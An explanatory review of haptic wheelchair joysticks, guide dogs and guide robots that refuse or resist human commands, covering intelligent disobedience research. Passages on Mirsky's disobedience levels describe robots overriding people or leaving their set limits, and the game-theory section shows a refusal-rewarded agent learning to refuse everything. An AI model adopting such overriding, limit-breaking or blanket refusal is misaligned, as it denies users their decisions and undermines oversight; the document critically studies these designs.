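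These findings suggest that no single rule suits all wheelchairs. A competent driver has a strong claim to decide about risks to herself but, as in Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, not about risks to other people. A wheelchair could apply that distinction only if its sensors could reliably distinguish a table leg from a child's leg. If a clinician approved the chair only because it prevents collisions, a permanent driver override would remove the reason for the approval.

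As a compromise, Loke and colleagues' chair has a button that temporarily overrides LUCI, and with it REACT. To control REACT alone, users could choose a switch that stays on or off, or a button that suspends it for 30 seconds. The researchers could connect these functions to external switches for people who could not reach the standard controls. Thirty seconds without REACT's steering corrections may be long enough to park at a table, and the driver does not have to remember to turn them back on. But LUCI would still limit her speed near the table, so if the chair stops short, she has to know which system stopped it before she can choose the right button.

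## Wheelchair joysticks that resist the hand

If a wheelchair stops short of a table, the driver can more easily work out why if she felt the joystick stiffen on the way there. *Powered Wheelchair Navigation Assistance through Kinematically Correct Environmental Haptic Feedback* (Vander Poorten, Demeester and colleagues, 2012) describes a wheelchair fitted with a motorised joystick, so that the driver can feel that the software is going to override her command before the chair does so, and can resolve the conflict through the joystick.

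The stick's position still sets the chair's speed and direction. Suppose the woman pushes it forward to ask for 1 metre per second, and the sensors detect a wall. The motors then push the stick back towards the centre. If she lets it slide halfway, the chair slows to 0.5 metres per second. If she holds it in place, the chair keeps its speed. Under blending, the chair would have slowed while the stick stayed where it was.

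The motors in this joystick update their force about 1,000 times a second, but the sensors supply new measurements only ten times a second. The force therefore lags about a tenth of a second behind changes in the surroundings. A chair moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres in that time.

### Passive and active feedback

In the French doctoral thesis *Interfaces haptiques en tâches de contrôle pour personnes handicapées moteurs*, Hadj Abdelkader (2011) built two kinds of feedback into one wheelchair. In the passive mode, the stick is easier to push towards open space and stiffer to push towards an obstacle. The resistance never blocks the stick completely, so the driver can still move up to an object and touch it.

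The passive mode only resists movement in a direction. In the active mode, the motors also show the driver another direction by moving the stick, and the driver's hand with it, towards the middle of the nearest free space. If there is no free space ahead, the motors return the stick to its centre and the chair stops.

A stick that moves by itself could also drive the chair away after the driver lets go. In the active mode, Hadj Abdelkader's chair therefore moved only while the driver held down a button. The passive mode didn't need the button, because the stick sprang back to its centre when released.

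### Why distance alone misleads in a doorway

A simple rule for the resistance makes it grow as an obstacle gets closer:

F = k(1/d − 1/d₀)

F is the force on the stick, d is the distance to the obstacle, d₀ is the distance at which the force begins, and k sets how strong the force is. If k is 2 newton metres and d₀ is 1 metre, the driver feels nothing at 1 metre, 2 newtons at half a metre, and 6 newtons, about the weight of 600 grams, at a quarter of a metre. These numbers are illustrative, but several earlier haptic joysticks used forces that depended on distance.

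This works well in front of a wall, but it can make a doorway feel blocked even when the chair would fit through. For example, a chair 70 centimetres wide might be centred on a doorway 90 centimetres wide, with its front edge 30 centimetres short of the opening. Each side of the door frame is then 54 centimetres from the middle of that edge and produces a force of 1.7 newtons. The sideways parts of the two forces cancel out, but the backward parts add up to 1.9 newtons, about the same as for a wall half a metre ahead. Reducing k to make doorways feel open will make walls feel softer too.

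Vander Poorten and colleagues identify another problem with such rules, which treat a leftward push on the stick as a command to slide left. Most powered wheelchairs can't move sideways, so pushing the stick left makes them turn. If the driver is following a gentle curve that will just clear a cupboard on her right, a force on the stick away from the cupboard slows the chair and bends a path that was already safe. On a chair with its driven wheels at the front, turning left also swings the rear to the right, possibly into the cupboard.

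### A force based on the chair's path

Their remedy starts from what the chair will do if the driver holds the stick still. The stick's forward position sets the speed v, and its sideways position sets the rate of turn ω. Together they make the chair follow a circle with this radius:

r = |v| / |ω|

For example, a speed of 0.6 metres per second and a turning rate of 0.3 radians per second give a radius of 2 metres. If the driver pushes the stick half as far in the same direction, both numbers halve and the radius stays the same. The direction of the stick therefore sets the circular path, and the distance she pushes it sets only the speed. Straight ahead counts as a circle of infinite radius.

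The software checks 144 of these paths. It moves an outline of the chair along each one on a map of the surroundings and records the time t until the outline would hit something. It then sets the stick's stiffness in that direction:

stiffness = k_min + (k_max − k_min) × (t_max − t) / (t_max − t_min)

The stiffness stays at its minimum when t is longer than t_max and at its maximum when t is shorter than t_min. Suppose t_max is 4 seconds, t_min is 1 second, and the stiffness ranges from 1 to 5 newtons per centimetre. Holding the stick 3 centimetres from its centre then takes 3 newtons if the path is clear for at least 4 seconds, and 15 newtons if it is clear for 1 second or less.

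In the doorway, the straight path is clear, so the stick moves forward easily. It stiffens only in directions that would drive a corner of the chair into the frame, so the driver can feel where the gap is. The researchers made a passive version that pulls the stick back towards its centre and an active one that also pushes it sideways, towards a clearer path.

A closed door, or a table the driver wants to reach, still makes the stick stiff. The researchers suggest that the software could treat continued pushing as evidence that she means to go there and reduce the stiffness, but they left this for later work. In their first test, one user drove along a corridor of cardboard boxes with ordinary stiffness and with each of the two versions. The force maps show that the stick guided the user along the route and left the user free to make a U-turn where the corridor was wide enough. The researchers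 did not compare collisions or driving times, so the test shows only that the method can work.

### What drivers did with the resistance

Hadj Abdelkader's experiment offers a better comparison of the two kinds of feedback. Ten able-bodied adults drove a 70-centimetre-wide chair through tight turns, a corridor and passages as narrow as 82 centimetres. They completed four laps in each feedback mode and four with no added force. The active mode was significantly faster than the other two over the whole course, and nobody hit anything in two of its three sections.

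The passive mode did not significantly change driving time or noticeably reduce collisions. Drivers said its resistance was harder to perceive than the active force, so they may not notice when a machine uses it to object to a command without taking over.

Everyone drove without added force first, so practice may have helped in the later sessions, although it should have helped in the passive mode too. The thesis repeats the test with a desktop haptic arm instead of a joystick. Collisions were again most common without assistance, and again only the active mode saved significant time. *Haptic feedback control of a smart wheelchair* (2012) also describes the two modes.

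In the cramped sections, the driver and the software agreed on the direction only about half the time, often because the software had found no free direction to suggest. Drivers therefore needed to be able to overcome the joystick's forces easily, and Hadj Abdelkader had tuned the forces to allow this.

Researchers at INSA Rennes used the method described earlier, which divides the joystick's commands into allowed and forbidden ones, to push on the stick. In their pilot study, *Design of a haptic guidance solution for assisted power wheelchair navigation* (2018), four able-bodied people had significantly fewer collisions when the force was on. The researchers wanted the force to help drivers understand their surroundings better, but fewer collisions are weak evidence that it did, since a driver can avoid a wall by letting the stick guide her hand.

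Instead of using a formula, Kucukyilmaz and Demiris (2018) trained software to imitate the forces that a human assistant applied to the joystick remotely. Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues (2023) reported in *Model-based shared control approach for a power wheelchair driving assistance system* that drivers put less effort into moving the joystick when they had force feedback.

### When the driver pushes back

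Nguyen and colleagues programmed their software to give up its guidance if the driver and the motors push in opposite directions for more than 1.5 seconds, with forces that differ by more than a set threshold. It then goes back to helping the driver steer where she wants, and does not interfere again until the danger it detected has passed.

The researchers tested the rule in a simulator with one participant, who had already driven the route. This time, the researchers had added an obstacle that the software could detect but the participant could not see. As the chair approached the obstacle, the participant felt strong resistance from the joystick but kept pushing and overcame it.

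The researchers count this as a success because the participant made the final decision, but that decision was wrong. The resistance was easy to notice and contest, but it gave the participant no reason to reconsider. When the software stopped resisting, the force suddenly dropped, which a driver could easily take as a sign that the way was now clear.

The software also looks only 1 to 1.5 seconds ahead, so unless the chair slows down, a driver who pushes for 1.5 seconds may reach the obstacle before the conflict with the software is resolved. In the simulator, the chair did slow down when the software intervened.

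*Collaborative Teleoperation with Haptic Feedback for Collision-Free Navigation of Ground Robots* (Coffey and Pierson, 2022) describes a system that never overrides the person, so it needs no such rule. The system is for a small wheeled robot driven by remote control, though Coffey and Pierson also have wheelchairs in mind. One force pushes the operator's hand away from the nearest obstacle, and another pulls it towards a safe path. The forces act only when needed, and the operator can overcome them, for instance in a situation the robot cannot interpret.

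In 100 simulations, the robot always reached its goal without a collision. However, the simulated operator always followed the forces. Coffey and Pierson's mathematical proof of safety also assumes that the operator does this, so it doesn't apply when a person pushes through the resistance. An experimenter also drove a real robot in two test environments, and the haptic device buzzed slightly. Coffey and Pierson plan to study how this affects users.

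### Agreement in remote control

Like wheelchair drivers, remote operators can lose some control to software that keeps the robot safe. In *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021) found that haptic feedback made operators agree more with the robot and feel more satisfied.

Chen, Xu and colleagues later used resistance to show which object a robot arm was heading for, in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026). Twelve people steered an arm towards items on a desk. The software predicted which item the person wanted and made the arm respond readily in that direction and sluggishly in others. It only added drag when its confidence in the prediction was low, and actively guided the arm when confidence was high.

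Chen, Xu and colleagues measured disagreement by comparing the directions of the person's and the robot's commands. Blending alone did not reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and it increased disagreement when people kept changing their minds about the target. Adding the resistance reduced disagreement significantly, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Participants also rated the robot's cues as easier to perceive and understand with the resistance.

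Closer agreement between the person's commands and the robot's can mean that the person has understood the robot or that they have given in to it, which is a concern if people are meant to be able to object. Nine of the 12 participants had a background in robotics, so they may have found the cues easier to interpret than most people would.

The method worked with an ordinary game controller as well as with a haptic device. The controller's sticks did not push back, so people had to judge the resistance from the arm's movement. A wheelchair could also show resistance through its movement, without a motorised joystick, but its driver would again have to wonder whether the software or the battery was making the chair sluggish.

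### Vibration instead of force

An armband that vibrates on the side where there is an obstacle can warn the driver without pushing on the joystick. The armband developed at INSA Rennes has four small motors spaced around the limb, and the user can wear it on an arm or a leg, wherever they have enough feeling. Because it can't move the driver's hand, the driver needs no strength to steer against its warning.

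Nguyen and colleagues report that in an earlier test, an armband failed to guide a driver around obstacles because the driver found the sustained vibration uncomfortable. In a narrow corridor there is always an obstacle nearby, so a warning based on closeness may never stop. The armband could vibrate only when the danger changes, but then a driver who missed the signal would not get another.

A handle could also vibrate. In *Design of Haptic Rendering Techniques for Navigating with a Multi-Actuator Vibrotactile Handle*, 18 people tried to follow a path on foot through an 8-by-8-metre room, guided by vibrations in different parts of the handle. Between 80% and 100% succeeded, depending on how the handle presented the directions. A thesis on the handle also describes a pilot study with regular powered-wheelchair users. But following directions is easier than interpreting an objection, because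 the person doesn't need to know why the path turns.

### Where the hazard is, but not what it is

A driver can feel a force on the hand even while looking elsewhere. *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022) notes that haptic feedback suits immediate corrections because it triggers fast reflexes. A reflex helps a driver who is about to hit a wall, but it can also make her yield to the joystick before she has decided whether she agrees with the correction.

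A joystick that stiffens in one direction and loosens when the chair turns away is hard to mistake for one with a flat battery or a worn spring, since a worn spring would feel the same wherever the chair was. The difference is less clear if the joystick's motors also help the driver move the stick during ordinary driving. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the motors normally supplied about half the force needed, so a stick that suddenly felt heavier could mean either that there was an obstacle or that the help had stopped. The wheelchair trials mostly measured time, collisions and effort, so they provide little evidence about whether drivers could distinguish deliberate resistance from a fault.

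With path-based forces, the driver can feel which directions are blocked and roughly how soon she would hit something. But, as with a steering wheel, the force doesn't show what caused it, so a wall and a toddler feel the same if they are equally far along her path. She has to look to tell which it is, and a driver with poor sight may not be able to see.

Designers could use different touch patterns for different hazards. *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (Huang, Aseeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, using wristbands for people who control a robot remotely. The wristbands use abstract patterns to signal confirmations and exceptions, rather than reproducing what the robot touches. A wheelchair could use one pattern for a person and another for an object, but the driver would have to learn them, and the sensors would have to distinguish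 people from objects.

A picture may be easier to understand than force alone. *Multimodal Shared Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* cites an experiment by Vreugdenhil and colleagues in which users accepted assistance more readily when it combined force with a visual display than when it used only force. The force could alert the driver to a problem at once, and a small screen could show what the sensors had found.

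### Drivers who cannot push through

All the drivers in the Hadj Abdelkader and INSA Rennes trials were able-bodied. *Haptic control for powered wheelchair driving assistance* (2015) proposes force feedback to help people with severe motor disabilities, which can cause tremor and spasms that make driving unsafe and exhausting. Because of these symptoms, the people who would benefit most from the feedback may also be the least able to resist it.

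Vander Poorten and colleagues note that many wheelchair users tire easily and cannot produce large forces. Their joystick can push with up to 40 newtons, about the weight of 4 kilograms, but much smaller forces can overpower a weak driver. Under the distance rule, with k at 2, a driver who can push with at most 3 newtons could not keep the stick forward once the chair was within 40 centimetres of a table. For her this would amount to a refusal, although a stronger driver would feel the same force only as resistance.

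Halving k would let her get within 25 centimetres. Designers could measure how hard each user can push and keep the maximum force below that, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting users adjust the amount of assistance with a simple knob. But a force weak enough for her to overcome may be too faint for someone with reduced sensation in the hand. A driver with both limited strength and reduced sensation would need a different warning, such as a light, a sound or an armband worn where she still has feeling.

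Active feedback is even harder on a weak driver, because the motors can move her hand in a direction she doesn't want to go. She can stop Hadj Abdelkader's chair by releasing the button, if she can open her fingers in time, but that doesn't help her steer where she wants to go.

Tremor and spasms make it difficult for software to detect when a driver is objecting. A trembling hand may change direction several times a second and so never push steadily for the 1.5 seconds that Nguyen and colleagues' rule requires. A spasm might last that long and overrule the software without the driver intending it.

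These drivers need a way to insist that does not depend on strength. Vander Poorten and colleagues' idea of reducing the stiffness when the driver persists would suit someone who is weak but steady. For someone with spasms, a separate switch operated by the head, a foot or the breath would be safer. It might require two presses so that a single involuntary movement has no effect. The switch should reduce the resistance to a level the driver can overcome instead of turning it off, so that she can still feel where the obstacle is as she approaches.

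## Guide dogs and guide robots that stop

When a guide dog refuses a command, its handler may feel only that the dog has stopped, whereas a stiff joystick shows its user which direction the software opposes. Blind people still rely on the dog's signal at busy crossings, and engineers who build robots to guide them have used it as a model. Such a simple signal can be enough because the handler knows what the dog has learned to stop for and can often find the reason with a foot or a hand.

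### A refusal at the kerb

When a blind man walks to a café with his guide dog, he holds the rigid handle of its harness in his left hand. He decides where to go, and the dog finds a clear path along the pavement. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on guidework defines "forward" as a command to set off and keep to a consistent line until there is an obstacle or a change in elevation, so a dog that stops at a kerb is obeying. The man feels the edge with his foot and knows that they have reached a street.

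To decide when to cross, he listens until the traffic is moving parallel to his path, then says "forward" again. As The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* explains, the dog has to watch for cars that may still enter the crossing, such as by running the light or turning right on red. If one is coming, the dog stays at the kerb. This time it is refusing a command, and its refusal is the standard example of intelligent disobedience.

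The two stops feel much the same through the handle. The man can tell them apart because he has already found the kerb, so it can't be why the dog won't move now. The most likely reason is traffic, and he may hear the car. If the car is quiet, the dog's refusal to move may be his only sign of it.

Dogs respond to danger in different ways. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a guide-dog school's lecture for handlers, warns that a dog may stop or back up in the middle of a crossing, or step back from the kerb when a large or loud vehicle turns in front of it. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on barricades and traffic adds that some dogs speed up to get past a car and others only watch it. The school considers all these responses appropriate, and handlers learn their own dog's habits during training.

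### How the handler finds the reason

Many stops are for hazards other than traffic. Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) gives the example of a dog that notices a large gap in front of the bus its handler has told it to board. Although the dog can't describe the gap, the handler can find it by feeling with a foot.

Pilot Dogs' *Navigating Obstacles* (2023) gives a routine for when the dog stops and the handler doesn't know why. He first feels ahead with his right foot for a kerb or a step. If there is none, he stretches out his right arm, sweeps it from side to side and then raises it over his head to check for branches. If he still finds nothing, he says "Let's go", which in this situation is the command for the dog to move closer to whatever it stopped for. Once he has touched the obstacle, he praises the dog and lets it find a way round.

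When the dog stops, the handler knows to check, which shows him the reason and helps him catch mistakes. Pilot Dogs admits that a distracted dog and a dog steering round an obstacle can feel very similar at first. With experience, handlers learn that a dog avoiding something usually tugs to one side and quickly returns to its line, whereas a distracted dog often leaves the line for good and pulls harder.

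In the interviews for *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, the drawback guide dog users mentioned most often was that a dog can get lost and lead its owner the wrong way. They also mentioned distraction and miscommunication. But one person used the dog's habits to navigate. The dog always goes for a drink halfway along a certain forest path, so its owner can tell where they are, though a stranger who didn't know the habit couldn't.

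Handlers also have to keep the refusals reliable, so Pilot Dogs tells them to practise, preferably once on every walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car approaches on the near side, and says "forward" just before it passes. The dog should disobey, and the handler praises it when it does. If it starts to move, he holds it back. If the dog becomes so wary that it is reluctant to leave kerbs, he stops practising for a few days.

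### How a handler can insist

The handler can repeat his command, but a well-trained dog will ignore him while the danger lasts. He can also push the dog into the street with the harness. Pilot Dogs warns that handlers who habitually rush their dogs this way teach them that instant obedience matters more than checking for cars, so each time he forces the dog forward, it becomes less likely to refuse the next time.

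A handler whose dog refuses to lead him can also let go of the harness handle and step off the kerb by himself, an option that a wheelchair user lacks. According to Guide Dogs for the Blind, a dog has no responsibility to guide until its handler takes hold of the handle and tells it to start.

The handler judges when it is safe to enter the street, and the guide dog reacts to cars the handler has missed. Pilot Dogs stresses that nobody can guarantee that a dog will respond correctly, since dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles are.

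### What robot designers learned from handlers

For *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022), Hwang, Xia and colleagues interviewed five handlers and three trainers, watched most of them at work, and walked blindfolded with four guide dogs. One handler said she needs a handle because she has to feel the dog move: "if it stops, I would stop." A soft leash makes a dog's movements much harder to interpret.

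Guide dog handlers walk beside the dog's hindquarters, so when the dog stops at a kerb, the edge is within one step of their foot. Some earlier guide robots had the person walk behind them or hold a soft leash. Either arrangement could have let people notice that the robot had stopped but made it harder for them to find out why.

The researchers put a rigid dog handle on a four-legged robot called Summer and added two buttons for adjusting its direction and speed. Summer's software sorts what appears in its camera images into 150 categories, then merges these into "floor" and "not floor". The robot stops if too much of the area just ahead is "not floor". After the merge, the software no longer distinguishes a person from a wall, so even if Summer could speak, it would need the original categories to name the obstacle.

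Kim, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People*, compared a rigid harness handle with a leash. Eighteen people with impaired vision (15 cane users and three guide dog users) walked with a robot about the size of a Labrador, and 16 preferred the harness. With the leash, they often mistook a sidestep for a turn, and when it went slack they paused until they were sure where the robot was heading. Everyone tried the harness first, so familiarity may have influenced their preference, but it doesn't easily explain why they confused sidesteps with turns.

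The same people rated from 1 to 5 how clearly they could recognise the robot's movements through the harness. Stepping backwards scored 4.6, while a sidestep towards the person scored 3.6. Since dogs sometimes back away from a turning vehicle, a robot might use the same movement to refuse. However, the researchers had told participants to expect backward steps, and the robot was not refusing anything when it took them.

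Participants disagreed about how easy the robot should be to push off course. Of the 12 who had a preference, nine wanted it to yield less, because a guide that gave way felt unreliable. But three participants liked the more yielding of the robot's two gaits because they could stop or redirect it, for example when a door was closing. Designers of steering wheels that push back face the same trade-off.

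A sudden stop is also harder to follow than a gradual one. In *GuideNav*, Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025) had three blind handlers and a blindfolded dog trainer walk outdoor routes with a robot. The trainer said that when a dog approaches a curve, "you can feel through the harness that the dog is slowing", and that the robot gave fewer such cues. Handlers and trainers wanted smoother movement and clearer signals at kerbs, crossings and turns. The researchers concluded from a larger set of interviews that a guide robot should stop within one stride of the kerb, so the person can feel for it and decide when to continue.

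### What the Spot robot could and could not do

In *See Spot Guide*, Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues (2024) fitted a handle to Boston Dynamics' robot Spot. They designed it with a blind colleague who had worked with guide dogs for decades, and tested it with her and 20 sighted people.

Spot did use the handle to explain one kind of stop, at stairs. At the foot of a short flight, it stopped, raised its front and lowered its rear, which lifted the person's hand. After three seconds it climbed. Before going down, it tilted so that the hand pointed downwards. But Spot descends stairs backwards, so it had to turn round at the top, and one participant was too disoriented by then to tell which way the tilt pointed.

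In a table comparing Spot with a guide dog, Hata and colleagues list intelligent disobedience as "possible" for the robot, but their discussion shows that this is a hope for the future. They write that neither Spot nor any other robot in this line of research can yet detect and communicate unknown dangers as a guide dog does. They also acknowledge that the user can feel through the handle how Spot is moving, but not why it is avoiding something.

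Spot's safety features caused a different problem, because they make the robot move away from anything that comes too close to its cameras, including the person it is leading. With an early, shorter handle, people came into the cameras' view as they turned, and Spot's movements became increasingly erratic. A handler who felt this might search the pavement for an obstacle, not realizing that Spot was avoiding his leg.

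### Blocking unsafe steps

A robot can protect the person as well as itself if its software predicts where both of them will be. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) describes such a method, called action shielding. The person gives a general command such as "forward" or "left", and the software assigns a probability to each of ten small movements, including a step ahead, a sidestep and a stop.

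Before the robot moves, the shield draws four circles, one around the robot and one around the person at their current positions, and one around each where they would be after the movement. It then draws a single outline around all four. If the robot's laser sensor detects anything inside the outline, the shield treats the movement as unsafe and multiplies the movement's probability by a suppression factor between 0 and 1.

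For example, the software might give a step ahead a probability of 0.6, a sidestep 0.3 and a stop 0.1 when the step ahead would bring the man's shoulder into a door frame. With a factor of 0, the shield rules out the step ahead, and the probabilities of the sidestep and the stop rise to 0.75 and 0.25. With a factor of 0.5, the step ahead and the sidestep would each have a probability of about 0.43, so the robot might still take the unsafe step. The researchers used 0.5 while the software was learning, so that it could explore, and 0 when the robot guided people.

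In simulated buildings with perfect sensors, turning on the shield raised the share of collision-free runs from 32% to 92%. With noisy sensors, the share rose from 52% to 72%, or to 84% if the software had also trained with a factor of 0.5. A blindfolded sighted person then followed the real robot along three indoor routes of 121 to 146 metres without a collision. But the shield sometimes failed even in simulation, because the laser sensor has blind spots.

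Kim and colleagues describe no signal to tell the user when the shield has acted. The user would feel the robot step aside, but it also steps aside when the shield hasn't acted. A stop is ambiguous too. If the user tells the robot too early to turn left, it should continue to the next available turning, or stop if there isn't one. The user may therefore not know whether the robot has stopped because a turn would be dangerous or because there is nowhere to turn.

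### Five steps towards a refusal

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, ask for a robot that refuses because it understands what the person is trying to achieve. They divide the process into five steps, which in the café example would work like this:

1. **Global objectives.** The robot has standing aims, such as keeping the man safe.
2. **Local objectives.** It works out what he wants at the moment, which is to reach the café.
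3. **Plan recognition.** It works out how he means to get there, since he could use this crossing or another one nearby.
4. **Consistency check.** It finds that stepping out in front of a car conflicts with keeping him safe.
5. **Mediation.** It decides what to do about the conflict. It might wait for the car to pass or lead him to another crossing.

Mirsky and Stone do not count a fixed safety limit as intelligent disobedience. Their example is a wheelchair that keeps its user from hitting a wall, which requires no reasoning about the user's goal. By that standard, action shielding doesn't qualify either, because the shield only checks the next step for collisions. Someone who feels only the stop can't tell the difference, but a robot that knows its user is heading to a café can then offer another way to get there.

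Mediation may also involve force. Handlers urge a hesitant dog on with the command "hop up". Mirsky and Stone want the robot to ignore this command when a car is coming and to use enough force to keep the person from stepping out. A guide dog at the kerb does less than this. In the 2022 measurements by Hwang and colleagues, even a strongly pulling dog mostly exerted less than 40 newtons. A robot that held back a determined adult would be physically restraining the person as well as refusing to lead. Mirsky and Stone recognise that using such force may conflict with the person's autonomy and makes the designers accountable for what follows.

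### Mirsky's levels of disobedience

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, arranges disobedience on a scale adapted from the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent decides for itself | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | None, though a factory arm with a faulty motor may appear to disobey |
| 1 | How to support a person's actions | A grammar checker corrects an error that the user chose to leave |
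| 2 | Certain well-defined tasks | A guide dog refuses to cross the street |
| 3 | Everything, under some conditions | A guide dog pulls its handler away from an obstacle |
| 4 | Everything, within limits that people set | A warehouse robot breaks out of its fenced area to remove explosives from a fire |
| 5 | Everything | A farm-management system switches to crops outside its mission |

The levels are not entirely consistent. Mirsky writes that at level 1 the user decides whether to accept a correction, yet the grammar checker in the example overrides the user.

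The scale measures how much the agent takes over, not how much the person notices. The dog at level 3 overrides its handler's path, but a trainer told Hwang and colleagues in 2022 that someone could work with a guide dog for ten years and never learn that a particular obstacle existed, because the dog steers smoothly around it. The level 2 refusal is more obvious because it stops the person. Handlers have little reason to object to the detours, since they have left avoiding obstacles to the dog.

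Mirsky also describes a guide robot that looks further ahead. Its handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing he can't navigate safely, so the robot immediately proposes a different route. This may be more helpful than waiting until the crossing, but the handler's usual check wouldn't reveal the problem. If the robot simply refused to turn, he could sweep his arm through the air and find nothing, because the crossing would be several streets away.

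The paper recommends that agents explain when they override people, and cites research in which operators did better when they could ask for information as needed than when they received it in a fixed sequence. A guide dog's "Let's go" routine already works this way, since the handler asks for the reason only when he can't find it himself. Mirsky's safeguard on control is less useful to the handler because it reserves ultimate control for the robot's human designers, who won't be present when the robot stops at a kerb.

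### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the relationship between handler and guide dog as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. The leader, who represents the handler, proposes an action. The follower, who represents the dog, can obey or disobey. The action happens if the follower obeys; otherwise nothing changes.

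Each action reaches the goal, harms the leader or does neither. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but can't tell harmful actions from those that do neither. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or comes to harm.

Suppose the café is round the next corner. At the kerb, the man can say "forward", which would take him into the path of a car, or "left", which leads along the pavement to a second crossing. Neither command brings him straight to the café, so he can't tell which is dangerous. At the second crossing, "forward" takes him to the door. The table gives the points for each step, with the man's first and the dog's second.

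| Command | Dog obeys | Dog disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| "Forward" at the first crossing (harmful) | −1, −1 | 0, +1 |
| "Left" along the pavement (harmless) | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| "Forward" at the second crossing (reaches the café) | +1, 0 | 0, −1 |

(The dog's −1 for obeying a harmful command comes from the version of the game that Hornig and Mirsky wrote for training software.)

The dog's best choice at each step is to refuse the first command and obey the other two. The man tries "forward", the dog refuses, and he turns left and reaches the café. The dog needs no reward for getting him there, which could make a real system simpler to design, because its software could focus on safety without information about the destination.

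Hornig and Mirsky generalise this by working backwards from the last step. They conclude that if the goal is reachable and both sides play their best, the leader gets there in a finite number of steps. They call the other case a safety trap, in which every harmless action leads to another place from which the goal can't be reached. The follower can then keep the leader safe by refusing harmful commands forever, but the leader will never reach the goal.

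The scoring behind this result seems to leave a loophole. Suppose three of the four commands available at a kerb are harmful, and the man picks one of the four at random each time. A dog that refuses the harmful commands and obeys the harmless one earns three points on average before the pair move on. A dog that refuses everything gains a point three times out of four and loses one otherwise, so it averages half a point per command for as long as the man keeps trying, and eventually overtakes the obedient dog. Designers who reward a machine for each justified refusal may get one that stays where refusals are needed.

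The game also leaves out much of a real street crossing. The leader always recognises an action that reaches the goal, and such an action is never harmful. If the café were directly across the street, the man would know before he spoke whether he could cross safely, so he couldn't make the mistake that guide dogs are there to catch. The game's world doesn't change either, so waiting for the car to pass would achieve nothing. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge this second limitation and that a real follower may make mistakes.

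In the game, the leader can infer from a refusal alone that the command was harmful, because the follower is never wrong and, when it plays as the theory intends, disobeys only harmful commands. A handler can infer the same from his dog's training, but with less confidence, so he uses his foot and hand to check in case the dog is wrong.

### Where a robot differs from a dog

According to Mirsky and Stone, a new handler trains with a dog for about two weeks and then spends years learning its habits. A robot's user could practise refusals at a quiet road, as dog handlers do. Hata and colleagues count regular software updates among a robot's advantages, but an update could change overnight what makes the robot stop, and the user would then have to learn its habits again.

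Robots also stop or go wrong for reasons that don't apply to dogs. On three of the walks in the GuideNav trials, the equipment overheated or a camera disconnected. Hwang and colleagues note that laser sensors are unreliable around glass, puddles and shiny floors. If a robot halts because of a false reading, the man can go through the whole routine with foot and arm and find nothing. He still can't conclude that the robot is wrong, because it could have stopped for a silent car beyond his reach.

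An invented example shows how much these errors matter. Suppose a man gives 2,000 "forward" commands at kerbs, and 100 of them are dangerous. His dog refuses 95 of the dangerous commands and, through distraction or excessive caution, 95 of the 1,900 safe ones, so half of its refusals are justified. A robot that detects danger equally well but wrongly refuses a fifth of the safe commands would refuse 475 times, and only 95 of those refusals, or 20%, would be justified. Its user would have good reason to start insisting when it refused, but some of the commands he insisted on would put him in the path of a car.

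Many user studies can't show how people would cope with such errors. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) points out that recent studies of what blind people need from robot guide dogs have mostly been "Wizard of Oz" tests, in which a hidden person does work that the robot appears to do by itself. The harness study used this method, so its participants could judge how a movement felt but did not have to deal with an autonomous robot's mistakes. More recent robots navigate by themselves. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes one that works in unfamiliar places without a prepared map and has a directional pad on its handle for commanding turns and changing speed.

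A robot can make up for some of this by talking. *From Woofs to Words* (2026) presents a guide robot that holds a spoken conversation with its user. Some earlier guide robots communicated only through the pull of a leash and gave the user no way to answer. The robot in Kim and colleagues' harness study also announced what it was doing. All 18 participants gave the top usefulness score to a sentence explaining that the robot was avoiding an obstacle, possibly a rubbish bin. But one participant found directional announcements redundant because the harness already conveyed the direction.

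At a crossing, unlike in a corridor, a robot's speech can make it harder for the user to listen to traffic. The robot could stop silently and give its reason only when asked, much as a guide dog leads its handler up to an obstacle when he says "Let's go". But the spoken reason would come from the same sensors as the stop. If they register a reflection as a barrier, the robot will report a barrier, and the user will have to decide whether to trust that report or his own hand, which feels nothing there.
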